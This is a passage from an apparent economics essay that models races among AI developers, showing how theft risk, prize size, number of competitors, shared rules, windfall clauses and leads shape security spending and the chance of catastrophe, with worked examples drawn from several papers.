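| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
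| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

The bottom row is closest to a safety model, because a robbed winner loses everything. As λ falls, security falls slowly at first, then very quickly. Below a λ of about 0.29, neither developer buys any security, because a robbed winner keeps so much that each developer gains more from extra speed than from security.

Above that point, developers are better off when theft would hurt them more. Each expects a payoff of 0.40 at λ = 0.8 but only 0.36 at λ = 0.3. A higher private loss makes both more careful, and they gain more from the thefts this prevents than they lose from the greater harm of each remaining theft. If only one developer had more to lose, only that developer would slow down.

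A developer's best level of security also depends on its rival's. At λ = 0.5, it is 0.71 against a rival with full security and still 0.41 against a rival with none. A fully secure rival is slow, so the developer is already likely to win and has less to gain from a little more speed.

External harm doesn't appear in the formula, so it has no effect on s*. Suppose a theft does other people harm worth five times the prize. If λ is 0.8, as it might be when the thief is a competitor, the expected external harm is 1.25 prizes. If λ is 0.3, as it might be when the thief is a state that doesn't sell to the developer's customers, the expected harm is 4.7 prizes. In this model, developers neglect the thefts that hurt them least, regardless of the harm to everyone else.

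### What changes under a common rule

Suppose a common rule sets one security level for every developer. All of them slow down by the same proportion, so each still wins with probability 1/n. Security then only makes a win worth more, and each developer's payoff becomes (1 − λ + λs)/n. This rises with s for any λ above zero, so the developers would jointly choose full security. With two developers and λ = 0.5, each would expect 0.50 instead of 0.38. They would agree to the rule out of self-interest, and it would also fully protect the public.

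Developers would also be tempted to break an agreement to keep full security. If one developer keeps it and the other lowers its security to 0.71, the second raises its chance of winning from 50% to 68% and its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.58. The developer that kept the agreement has an expected payoff of 0.32. A voluntary agreement therefore needs some way to check each developer's security, which is hard to do from outside.

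The rule works only if it binds everyone who might win. Suppose two developers adopt full security and a third, perhaps in another country, has none. The first two each have a speed of 0.2 and the third has a speed of 1, so the third wins five times out of seven.

The unanimous preference for full security also depends on the assumption that delay doesn't hurt developers if they all share it. If a model would take one year to build without any security, then at k = 0.8 it takes 20 months at a security level of 0.5 and five years at full security. Customers might find other solutions in that time, and investors might lose patience. At λ = 0.5, a win is worth 0.75 at the lower level and 1 at full security. If the longer wait reduced the prize by more than a quarter, the developers would prefer 0.5 to full security. They might still agree on a level in between, but the level they liked best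 would no longer necessarily be best for the public.

### How much depends on the simplifications

The cut-off at a λ of 0.29 comes from the assumption that every step of security slows a developer equally. If early steps slow a developer less than later ones, so that speed is 1 − ks², developers always choose some security as long as theft harms them at all. For λ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, they choose security levels of 0.40, 0.58 and 0.73, compared with 0.06, 0.50 and 0.75 under the original assumption. Security still rises with λ, but it no longer collapses when λ is low. This version is probably more realistic, because it fits RAND's account of rising costs better.

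A contest with less luck pushes in the other direction. In the 2013 model with no information, the highest score always wins. If a loser gets nothing and a robbed winner loses only the share λ, the same balancing of gain and loss gives

s = μ/n − (1 − λ)/λ.

With two developers and μ = 2, this means full security at λ = 1, 0.75 at λ = 0.8 and none at λ = 0.5. The claim that a developer will protect itself somewhat even when it keeps half the prize after a theft therefore holds only for some contest functions. A higher λ raises security in all three versions.

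The small model also assumes that a thief always succeeds against a developer with no security. If only half of all winners attract a capable thief, the expected private loss is half as large. A λ of 0.8 then has the same effect as 0.4, and security falls from 0.75 to 0.33. The chance of an attack is fixed here, as it is in Gordon and Loeb's model. A real thief might try harder if the AI model were more valuable, or turn to another developer if the defences were too strong. If the thief is the developer that lost the race, it also gets part of the prize, which would make losing less bad and reduce the incentive to hurry.

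Finally, external harm has no effect on s* because nobody makes the developer pay for it. Suppose a theft does other people harm worth twice the value of the prize, and courts make the developer pay 15% of that. Its private loss rises by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, and both developers in the original version raise their security from 0.50 to 0.75. Liability works only if someone discovers the theft and can trace the harm to the stolen model, which would be difficult if the thief were a foreign intelligence service.

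## Does a bigger reward for winning lower security?

A bigger prize gives a developer more to gain from speed, but it may also give the developer more to lose from carelessness. Precaution falls only if the gain grows faster than the loss. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of RAND, compare this gain and loss in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work.

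### RAND's two-country game

Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose once, and neither knows the other's choice. One of them will then develop AGI first. The game has four quantities:

- A is what the first country gets.
- B is what the second country gets, for instance by adopting the technology later.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. It is below 0.5.
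- c is the damage that each country suffers if either of them accelerates, for instance from an AGI that nobody controls or from a war between great powers.

Two countries at the same pace have equal chances. If its rival stays at the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and costs it c, so accelerating pays if

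(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the rival accelerates, both countries suffer c anyway. Matching the rival then brings the same gain with no extra harm, so a country is always better off doing it.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80, or 24. The table shows one country's payoff for two values of c.

| Choices | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
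| Both stay at the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 54 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 26 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, the game has two equilibria, one where both stay at the baseline and one where both accelerate, and the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other.

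A bigger prize can turn the safer game into the prisoner's dilemma. If A rises to 140 while c stays at 30, the gain from accelerating is 36, and staying at the baseline is no longer stable. If c also rose by half, to 45, staying at the baseline would still be stable.

A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a similar comparison for a complete pause. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from a disaster and P the probability that building the technology causes one. A country can expect (1 − P)W − PD if it builds while its rival pauses, and 0 if both pause. A joint pause is therefore stable if P is above W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. A bigger reward raises the threshold. One commenter suggested the reward could be very large for the individuals in charge, who might hope the technology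 would save them from dying of old age.

In the post's model, the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, because nobody loses if both sides pause. But developers that secure their systems keep racing, and one of them will still lose. So a security race is closer to RAND's game, in which the gap between first and second place matters.

### When the race goes on for many rounds

Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, the countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI. If each country has to commit to one pace at the start, a joint baseline is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, and when staying at the baseline earns more in the meantime than accelerating alone. The second condition is demanding, because a country that moves faster would normally expect to earn more from ordinary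 progress.

Cooperation is easier if the countries can react to each other, because each could threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. A country that breaks away then has a head start for only one round, but it will eventually suffer c. With the numbers above, c at 10 and no difference in earnings along the way, the threat works if AGI has less than about a 42% chance of arriving in any one round. If the gap between A and B doubles, this limit falls to 21%. The threat also works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

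Tan (2026) objects in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the race is already under way, so a country should assume that its rival will accelerate. The country will then suffer the loss from a shared catastrophe, c, whatever it does, so c doesn't affect its decision. Tan concludes that a worse shared catastrophe deters no one and only enlarges what he calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which countries deploy AGI even though they expect to lose overall by doing so. Smaller disasters wouldn't stop the race either, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

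Tan's argument holds only if the danger is the same whether one country races or two. If the second country adds to the danger, it still prevents some harm by holding back, so part of c remains in its decision. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among the changes that would alter their own game.

A developer's private loss from theft doesn't drop out in this way, because good security protects its weights even if its rival has none. In the first example, developers A and B competed for a prize of 100, and the winner lost 80 if its weights were stolen. If a thief were certain to rob any winner that skipped hardening, two careless developers would expect only 10 each. A developer that hardened alone would expect 20, and hardening would also be the better choice if its rival hardened. This can't happen in RAND's game, where accelerating is always the best reply to a rival that accelerates.

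### How much speed comes from the prize?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Texas A&M University economist Li Gan quantifies how strongly the prize for winning motivates developers. The modeled race begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

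A developer that devotes a larger share of its resources to research finishes the race sooner. But safety knowledge builds up with time, so a faster developer knows less about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe happens, every developer keeps a business and one also wins a prize.

A developer that falls behind in this contest still has a fair chance of winning. The contest's sensitivity, κ, is 0.075 per month, so a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A developer that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

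Hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, and it adds up over the race. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a total of 0.12, or about an 11% probability of catastrophe. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay would reduce the total. Let N be the number of developers, r the rate at which a month's delay reduces the value of a payoff, and π the prize's share of everything the developers would own at the end. Now suppose that one developer speeds up enough to finish a month earlier:

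- The industry's total hazard rises by V/N, because each developer accounts for one Nth of it.
- The developer gets its payoff a month sooner, which is worth a fraction r of that payoff.
- Its chance of winning rises from 1/N by κ(N − 1)/N². The prize is worth Nπ times its average payoff, so this raises its payoff by the fraction κ(N − 1)π/N.

In equilibrium the cost and the gains are equal:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

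Multiplying by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three developers, r = 0.25% and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 8.3% a month. A developer won't wait another month if that would reduce the hazard by less than this. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the total, the hazard externality for 0.50, and the contest for the prize for 7.5. The externality arises because each developer ignores the two thirds of the harm that fall on its rivals. The total rises with the number of developers, and it would fall to 0.25% if they all published every finding immediately.

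A rule that set the same research share for everyone would also lower the threshold to 0.25%. All three would finish together, so speed would no longer improve anyone's chance of winning. The next table compares the results.

| | Research share | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
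| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the share | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger that comes from the prize depends on which change is made first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers already count all the hazard they create, removing the contest lowers the probability from 33% to 6%, which is only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The contest and the uncounted hazard reinforce each other, because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard in effect gives three times the weight to every gain from speed.

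In the baseline, the prize is worth three times as much as the business each developer keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize were worth only as much as that business, π would fall to 0.25, developers would spend 8% of their computing power on research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If it were worth nine times as much, they would spend the maximum of 95%, and the probability would be 81%. Changing the contest sensitivity, which corresponds to decisiveness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, has almost the same effect: halving it gives a probability of 49%, and doubling it gives 81%. Experiments offer some support for this pattern. According to the literature review in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people often take greater risks when a contest is closer to winner-take-all, although the effect depends on the context.

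In Gan's model, the size of the prize matters only relative to the businesses that developers keep if they lose. If they had no such businesses, π would be 1 regardless of the prize's size. Developers would then lose only their chance at the prize in a catastrophe, so doubling the prize would double both the gain from speed and the loss from a catastrophe.

The numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and chooses κ to produce that result. The 7.5 points are therefore what remains of the scenario's total after subtracting the parts due to impatience and the hazard externality.

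The results also depend on the assumed probability that racing causes a catastrophe. At 25%, the prize accounts for 69% or 20% of the gap, depending on the order, and for 44% on average. If the probability is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality would push developers past a research share of 50% even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%, though he thinks the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates. The finding that a bigger prize makes developers faster is therefore better supported than any particular split of the gap among its causes.

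### Would developers undo a security rule by racing faster?

Gan also tests a rule that makes every developer spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The developers respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which is all they have left. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Based on the model's equations, it would have fallen to about 46% if they had kept research at 50%, so the extra research cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement. They speed up because the extra safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous.

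Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits, but not to a limit on speed. In the model, such audits can reduce the danger but can't slow the race. A voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't do much better. If one of the three developers cut its research share to 0.06%, the others would only cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 57%.

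A security rule might provoke a similar response. If the rule fixes the chance of theft, developers can't raise that chance again by hurrying, but they could hurry in other ways, such as by testing their models less, and the rule would give them a reason to. In the small security model with λ = 0.5, raising security from 0.5 to 1 raises the value of a win from 0.75 to 1, so any remaining way of getting ahead becomes a third more valuable. The rule would also slow every developer directly, through the speed cost k. Gan's safety rule has no such direct effect, because the developers can take the extra computing power from their customers.

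The wording of the rule would also matter. Gan's rule sets how much developers put into safety, but the resulting danger still depends on their speed. A security rule that only set a minimum budget would have the same weakness, because a developer could spend the money on guards and software and still let hundreds of researchers copy the weights to save time.

### Sharing the prize

A more direct approach is to make winning less valuable compared with losing. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. Bova and colleagues add such a clause to the 2013 model by having the winner give a share τ of its prize to good causes. For every developer, a prize that went entirely to those causes would be d times as bad as a disaster.

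After a safe win, the winner's payoff is 1 − τd and a loser's is lower by (1 − τ)e. Dividing this difference by the winner's payoff gives the effective enmity:

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, enmity (e) is 0.5, the leader's lead is 0.2 and d is 0.4. Without a clause, the leader chooses a precaution level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the developers pledge 71% of the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader chooses full precaution. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71 because it no longer risks a disaster, even though it gives away most of the prize. The runner-up's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.57.

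Developers gain most from a clause when the race is most dangerous. A leader that is far enough ahead to take full precaution anyway would only lose by signing. But when μ is 2 and e is 0.5, two developers that don't yet know which of them will lead both gain from pledging the whole prize, as long as d is no more than about 0.4.

Bova and colleagues propose that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, to prevent a developer from helping its rivals by signing alone. Making sure the winner pays is harder, since a company with such profits might be able to obstruct the courts. Tan treats prize sharing as a complement to private liability. Sharing reduces the reward for coming first, and liability raises the cost of deploying something unsafe.

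The same idea works in the small security model. With k = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, two developers each choose a security level of 0.50. If the winner gives the loser a quarter of whatever its win is worth, the winner keeps 75% and the loser gets 25%. Coming first then brings an advantage of only 50%, while the winner's own security still protects the 75% it keeps. The incentive for speed relative to security therefore falls by a third. Both developers now choose 0.69, and each one's expected payoff rises from 0.38 to 0.42.

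### When the size of the prize matters for security

The small model sets the prize at 1. If the prize is W instead, W multiplies a developer's whole payoff, so it doesn't change the best choice of s. Two developers with k = 0.8 and λ = 0.5 choose s = 0.50 whether the prize is a billion dollars or a trillion. A bigger prize raises the value of speed and the loss from theft in the same proportion.

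This changes if part of the loss is a fixed amount. A robbed developer may have to pay a set fine, compensate customers or rebuild its systems, at a cost that may not grow with the prize. If this fixed penalty is f, the total loss from theft is λW + f, which is the same as a private loss of λ + f/W. The table shows what happens with two developers, k = 0.8, λ = 0.3 and f = 0.2.

| Prize W | Loss from theft as a share of the prize | Security level |
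|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Extremely large | 0.30 | 0.06 |

A fine that deters carelessness in a small market may therefore have little effect in a large one. If the fine were 20% of the prize instead of a fixed 0.2, developers would choose 0.50 whatever the size of the prize. Damage to an existing business can also act as a fixed penalty. A developer with large sales of older models has more to lose from a scandal, but the risk of losing those sales deters carelessness less as the prize for the next model grows relative to them.

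The makeup of the prize can matter more than its size. In the earlier example where 60 of a prize of 100 came from exclusivity, λ was 0.6. With k = 0.8, two developers would choose a security level of 0.61. If the prize doubles to 200 and the extra 100 comes from exclusivity, λ rises to 0.8 and security rises to 0.75. If the extra 100 comes from customers who would stay after a theft, λ falls to 0.3 and security falls to 0.06, unless the bigger prize also draws better thieves.

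All of this applies to precautions that slow development. Other precautions mainly cost money, and for those a bigger prize raises security. In the simplest case of the Gordon and Loeb model, a company should remove 63% of its expected loss if the first dollar spent on security saves $2.72. If the prize doubles and theft still destroys the same share of it, the first dollar saves $5.44, and the company should remove 82%. Doubling the prize doubles the loss from falling six months behind, but not the price of an audit or a security engineer. A developer chasing a bigger prize might therefore hire more security staff but still refuse to cut the number of researchers who can access the weights.

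## Do more competitors mean less security?

In most race models, more competitors mean less security, and the biggest drop comes with the first rival. A developer without competitors can slow down to protect its prize without reducing its chance of winning, but once a second developer enters, any security the first one adds lowers that chance.

In the small security model with n developers, a developer that slows down by 1% loses about M% of its chance of winning, where M = 1 − 1/n. M is 0 for a lone developer, 0.5 with two and 0.8 with five, and approaches 1 as n grows. Security therefore reduces the chance of winning more in a larger field, but adds the same amount to the value of a win. The table shows the security levels that developers choose if k = 0.8.

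| Number of developers | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

At λ = 0.5, adding a second developer halves security, but all the developers after the fifth can together at most halve it again. Competition reduces security most when theft does the winner little harm. A lone developer with λ = 0.3 still chooses full security, because it has no reason to hurry in the model. A real monopolist with impatient investors might choose much less.

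The number of developers matters more when luck plays no part in the contest. In the version where the highest score always wins, with μ = 2 and λ = 0.8, security falls from 0.75 with two developers to 0.42 with three and 0.15 with five.

### When another rival makes the race safer

In two of the 2013 model's three information cases, more competitors mean less security, which is the usual result. If nobody knows any capability, a developer with more rivals is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. If everyone knows every capability, extra developers tend to shrink the leader's lead over the runner-up, which averages μ/(n + 1) with n developers. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk of disaster with public information rises from 0.12 with two developers to 0.27 with five.

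When developers know only their own capabilities, the risk at the same e and μ falls from 0.047 with two developers to 0.040 with five. A developer in this case takes full precaution if its capability is at least 1 + e(n − 1), and the most capable developer always wins. A disaster is therefore possible only if every developer is below that threshold:

- With two developers the threshold is 1.5. Both are below it with a probability of 14%, and the winner's average risk is then one third. Multiplying the two gives 0.047.
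- With five developers the threshold is 3. All five are below it with a probability of 24%, but the winner's average risk is then only one sixth, which gives 0.040.

The winner of the larger race cuts its precautions more often but less deeply, because the best of five developers is usually close to the threshold. Armstrong and colleagues explain the exception by saying that a larger field is less likely to have a winner with low capability. That is true for any fixed level of capability, but the threshold also rises as the field grows, and eventually that rise has the larger effect. The risk is 0.031 with three or four developers, 0.064 with six and 0.125 with seven.

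The exception also needs a high μ. At e = 0.5, adding a third developer to a two-developer race lowers the risk only if μ is above about 2.7. At e = 1, the threshold is about 5.1. If full security takes six months, capability alone would have to spread the finishing dates over more than about 16 months in the first case and 30 months in the second. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging groups to merge. They think splitting groups up would help only in very specific situations, and someone would have to make sure the new groups didn't remember each other's capabilities.

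In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds a broader exception. In his model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but a catastrophe hits everyone if the least restricted technology passes an unknown limit. A catastrophe is worth −1 to each player, losing safely is worth 0 and winning safely is worth π. All players choose the same restrictions, because a player that is more careful than the most reckless one gives up power without making anyone safer.

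The incentive to loosen restrictions is proportional to

[(n − 1)/n²] × απ/(1 + π/n),

where α measures how decisive a small advantage is. If π is no more than 1, two players are the worst case and further players make the outcome safer. In Polborn's numerical example, π is 0.1 and looser restrictions raise the risk in a straight line. For α = 3, his formula gives a catastrophe probability of 6.7% with two players, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. For α = 30, the figures are 42%, 32% and 21%. These are the safest equilibria. Dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium too, since nobody gains by being careful alone.

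More players help here because a little extra power is less likely to decide a contest among ten players than one between two. The harm from a catastrophe hardly shrinks as players are added, because a catastrophe harms the losers as well as the winner. The result changes if the prize matters more than the catastrophe. At π = 3, for example, the worst number of players is three.

Theft doesn't fit this exception well. A developer that loses the race has no prize to lose when a thief copies the winner's weights, and it may even welcome the theft. So a developer's expected loss from theft falls as its chance of winning falls. Polborn's result would apply better if a theft from any developer led the government to shut down the whole industry.

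### One pool of resources or several

Polborn also co-wrote a paper that reaches the opposite conclusion. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed brings AGI sooner and improves a firm's chance of reaching it first, but leaves less for reducing the risk of "doom", meaning an existential catastrophe. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so the industry moves faster and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

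A firm with no rivals would gain from speeding up only by getting AGI sooner. If ten firms each have a tenth of the total chance of winning, a firm that speeds up also takes some of its rivals' chances. It counts those chances as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from the transfer. With more firms, rivals hold more of the total chance, so each firm has more to take.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. Below it, firms have a positive expected payoff from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though the expected payoff is negative. This can be rational, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that winning is worth 100, that every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and that AGI has a 30% chance of causing one. The winner then expects 70 − 90 = −20, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if four rivals are going to build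 it anyway, a firm that stays out still expects to lose 90. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects 14 − 90 = −76, which is better.

Dziuda gives the same reason in a 2026 article from her own school, UChicago Harris: a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it is in the market. The argument is weaker if joining adds to the danger. If a fifth firm raised the probability of catastrophe from 30% to 35%, its expected payoff would be −92 if it joined and −90 if it stayed out. The negative-value race resembles Tan's "suicide region". Tan also cites Growiec and Prettner, who find that higher existential risk makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in reducing it.

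A developer's private loss from theft isn't enough to give the prize a negative value. A winner that loses a share λ of its prize keeps the rest, so winning is still worth something for any λ below 1. An insecure win would be worse than no win only if the developer expected fines or damages larger than the prize.

In the same model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also raises the risk of doom when the market is above the critical size, but lowers it in a smaller market, where firms may use the extra resources to become safer as well as faster. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire if there are only a few developers. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. The same logic might apply to SL5, since a developer short of money could hardly build its isolated networks and shielded buildings while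 racing.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan gives every developer its own computing power rather than a share of a fixed pool, so each new developer adds to the total. The hurdle in the next table is the monthly reduction in hazard that would persuade a developer to accept another month's delay.

| Number of developers | Hurdle | Research share | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
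|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A fifth developer would raise the hurdle again, but research shares are already at their maximum of 95%, so the probability of catastrophe would stay at 81%.

These figures assume that four developers moving at a given speed create no more total danger than two, so each developer's share of the danger shrinks as more join. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each developer adds a fixed amount of danger. His formula then gives hurdles of 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. With more than three developers, each has a smaller chance at the prize, and the business it keeps whether or not it wins makes up more of what it expects to own. Each developer may therefore do slightly less research, but more of them are taking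 risks. Total risk still rises with each added developer up to five, the most Gan calculates.

For theft, it is more natural to assume that the danger per developer stays fixed as more developers enter. A new developer with valuable weights gives thieves another target and doesn't make the existing developers' servers any safer.

### When only one developer holds back

According to UChicago Harris, the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predicts that if one firm can credibly commit to being slower and safer, its rivals will slow down too. This can leave every firm better off. A government project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect on private firms.

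The effect on rivals seems limited, judging by Gan's numbers. The next table compares the results when one of three developers cuts its research share from 50% and when all three do.

| Reduced research share | Rivals' share if one developer cuts | Catastrophe probability if one cuts | Catastrophe probability if all cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

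One developer acting alone achieves 27% to 30% of the reduction that a common rule would. Whether its rivals slow down too depends on how many there are. When one developer slows, each rival's chance of winning rises. This gives the rival a reason to slow down, because it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But if its chance is still below one half, it also has a reason to speed up, because extra speed now improves that chance by more than before.

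When one of n equal developers makes a small cut, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times the business that each developer keeps. With two developers that multiple is 0, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, which is exactly the multiple in Gan's baseline, and a small cut has almost no effect on the rivals. With four it is 8, so at the baseline prize a small cut gives the other three a reason to speed up. In Gan's numbers they can't, because their research shares are already at the maximum.

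In the small security model, one developer's commitment to security also influences its rivals less as the field grows. Suppose k = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, and one developer commits to full security whatever the others do. In a race between two, its rival raises its security from 0.50 to 0.71. With three developers, the two rivals each go from 0.35 to 0.44, and with five, the four rivals each go from 0.25 to 0.27. The careful developer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 32% in the race between two, from 33% to 13% with three developers, and from 20% to 6% with five.

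### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each decide when to release an AI system that may be unsafe. Releasing a system in the first of two periods publicly reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. If the firm waits, it can run private tests, which are less reliable. A firm that releases before its rival gets a larger share of the market. The two systems are likely to have similar faults because the firms build them with similar methods.

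Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safe system earns a firm 10 per period, an unsafe one costs it 30 in liability, and the chance of being unsafe is 30%. Releasing the system in the first period brings 7 − 9 = −2 on average in that period. If the system proves safe, the firm also earns 10 in the second period, which adds 7 on average and makes an early release worth 5. Now suppose the rival is releasing early and the two systems are so alike that its release will show whether both are safe. If the firm can still earn 8 from a safe system after waiting, then waiting is worth 5.6 and the firm waits. If it can earn only 6, waiting is worth 4.2 and the firm releases early.

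Choi and colleagues compare such choices with those that would maximise the two firms' joint profits. For a given advantage from going first, the firms race to release too early if the system is fairly likely to be safe. At a higher level of risk, they hold back too much, because each wants the other to do the experiment. At a very high level, neither releases early, which maximises their joint profits. A race is more likely if moving first brings a bigger advantage or if the two systems are more alike. Choi and colleagues describe a race as driven by FOMO, or "fear of missing out", when each firm releases early only because it expects the other to.

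Developers can learn less from each other's thefts than from each other's faulty products. A faulty product may fail in public, but a developer may not discover for years that a spy has copied its weights, and it may keep quiet when it does. Developers could also free-ride by letting a rival develop restricted interfaces or secure hardware and then copying the result. That would reduce early spending on security, but it could make security cheaper for everyone later.

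### More places to steal from, or one richer target

The models so far assume that only the winner's weights are worth stealing. In practice, the second-best model may be nearly as useful to a thief. If so, having more developers raises the risk of theft even if each one's security stays the same. Suppose thieves attack every developer, and each developer has a 90% chance of keeping its weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is 19% with two developers and 41% with five. To bring the risk down to 10%, each of the five would need about a 98% chance of keeping its weights.

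If security also falls as the race gets more crowded, the two effects compound. At the security levels in the first table for λ = 0.5, the chance of at least one theft is 75% with two developers, 96% with three and 99.9% with five. These figures overstate the danger if thieves concentrate on one developer or if the weaker models aren't worth much to them.

Merging the developers would remove both problems and save money. Each organisation pays only once for much of what strong security requires, such as an isolated network. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take a third of a company's budget. If three equal companies merged and the cost didn't grow, it would take a ninth of their joint budget. In practice some of the cost would grow, because a larger organisation has more staff to vet and more people who might pass on secrets.

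The objection to merging is that it puts the best people, methods and weights in one place. A state that now divides its effort among five companies could direct all of it at one, and might give that operation top priority. Defences that are enough to stop an ordinary state operation could then fail, so the merged developer's security level could fall even if its defences stayed the same.

How secure a merged developer must be to avoid making theft more likely depends on how secure the developers would be if they stayed separate. If five separate developers each have a security level of 0.9, there is a 59% chance that nobody steals from any of them, so a merged developer would need a level of at least 0.59 to do as well. If its weights were so much better that stealing them did twice the harm, it would need about 0.80. But if the race has led the five developers to cut their security to 0.25,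 even a heavily targeted merged developer would probably be safer.

To end the race, a merger also has to include every developer that might win. If five developers in one country merged but an equally fast foreign rival stayed out, two players would still be racing, and at λ = 0.5 the small model gives each a security level of 0.50 rather than 1.

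## Does a larger lead make a developer more secure?

So far, all the developers in the small security model have been equally fast. A developer that is ahead should be able to choose more security, because it can slow down and still win. The 2013 model supports this when everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader chooses precaution s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is enmity. If full security takes six months and e is 1, a lead of one month gives a security level of 0.17, three months gives 0.5 and six months gives 1. If e is 0.5, a lead of three months is enough for full security.

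A winner that suffers a theft still keeps part of its prize, so the runner-up would give up all its security to win. The leader can stop the runner-up from overtaking it only if its own security takes no more time than its lead. So the leader's security s equals its lead Δ, up to a maximum of 1, whatever share of the prize a theft would destroy.

In that model, the runner-up's security doesn't matter, because the runner-up never wins. Once luck plays a part, it sometimes does.

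### The leader gains security and the follower loses it

Suppose that developer A is twice as fast as developer B when both have the same security. As before, each developer's chance of winning is its share of their combined speed. A developer that gives up 1% of its speed loses q% of its chance of winning, where q is its rival's chance. The gain from a little more security equals the loss when

λ/(1 − λ + λs) = kq/(1 − ks).

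This is the earlier condition with q in place of M. With k = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, it becomes

s = (1 − 0.8q)/[0.8(1 + q)].

The two developers' choices must be consistent with their chances of winning, which happens when A has a 60.2% chance. B then has a q of 0.398, so A chooses a security level of 0.61, while A has a q of 0.602, so B chooses 0.40.

The leader has less to gain from speed than the follower because it is already likely to win, and it has more to protect. The table shows what happens as the lead grows.

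| A's speed relative to B's at equal security | A's security | B's security | A's chance of winning | Chance of a theft from the winner | Chance of at least one theft if thieves attack both |
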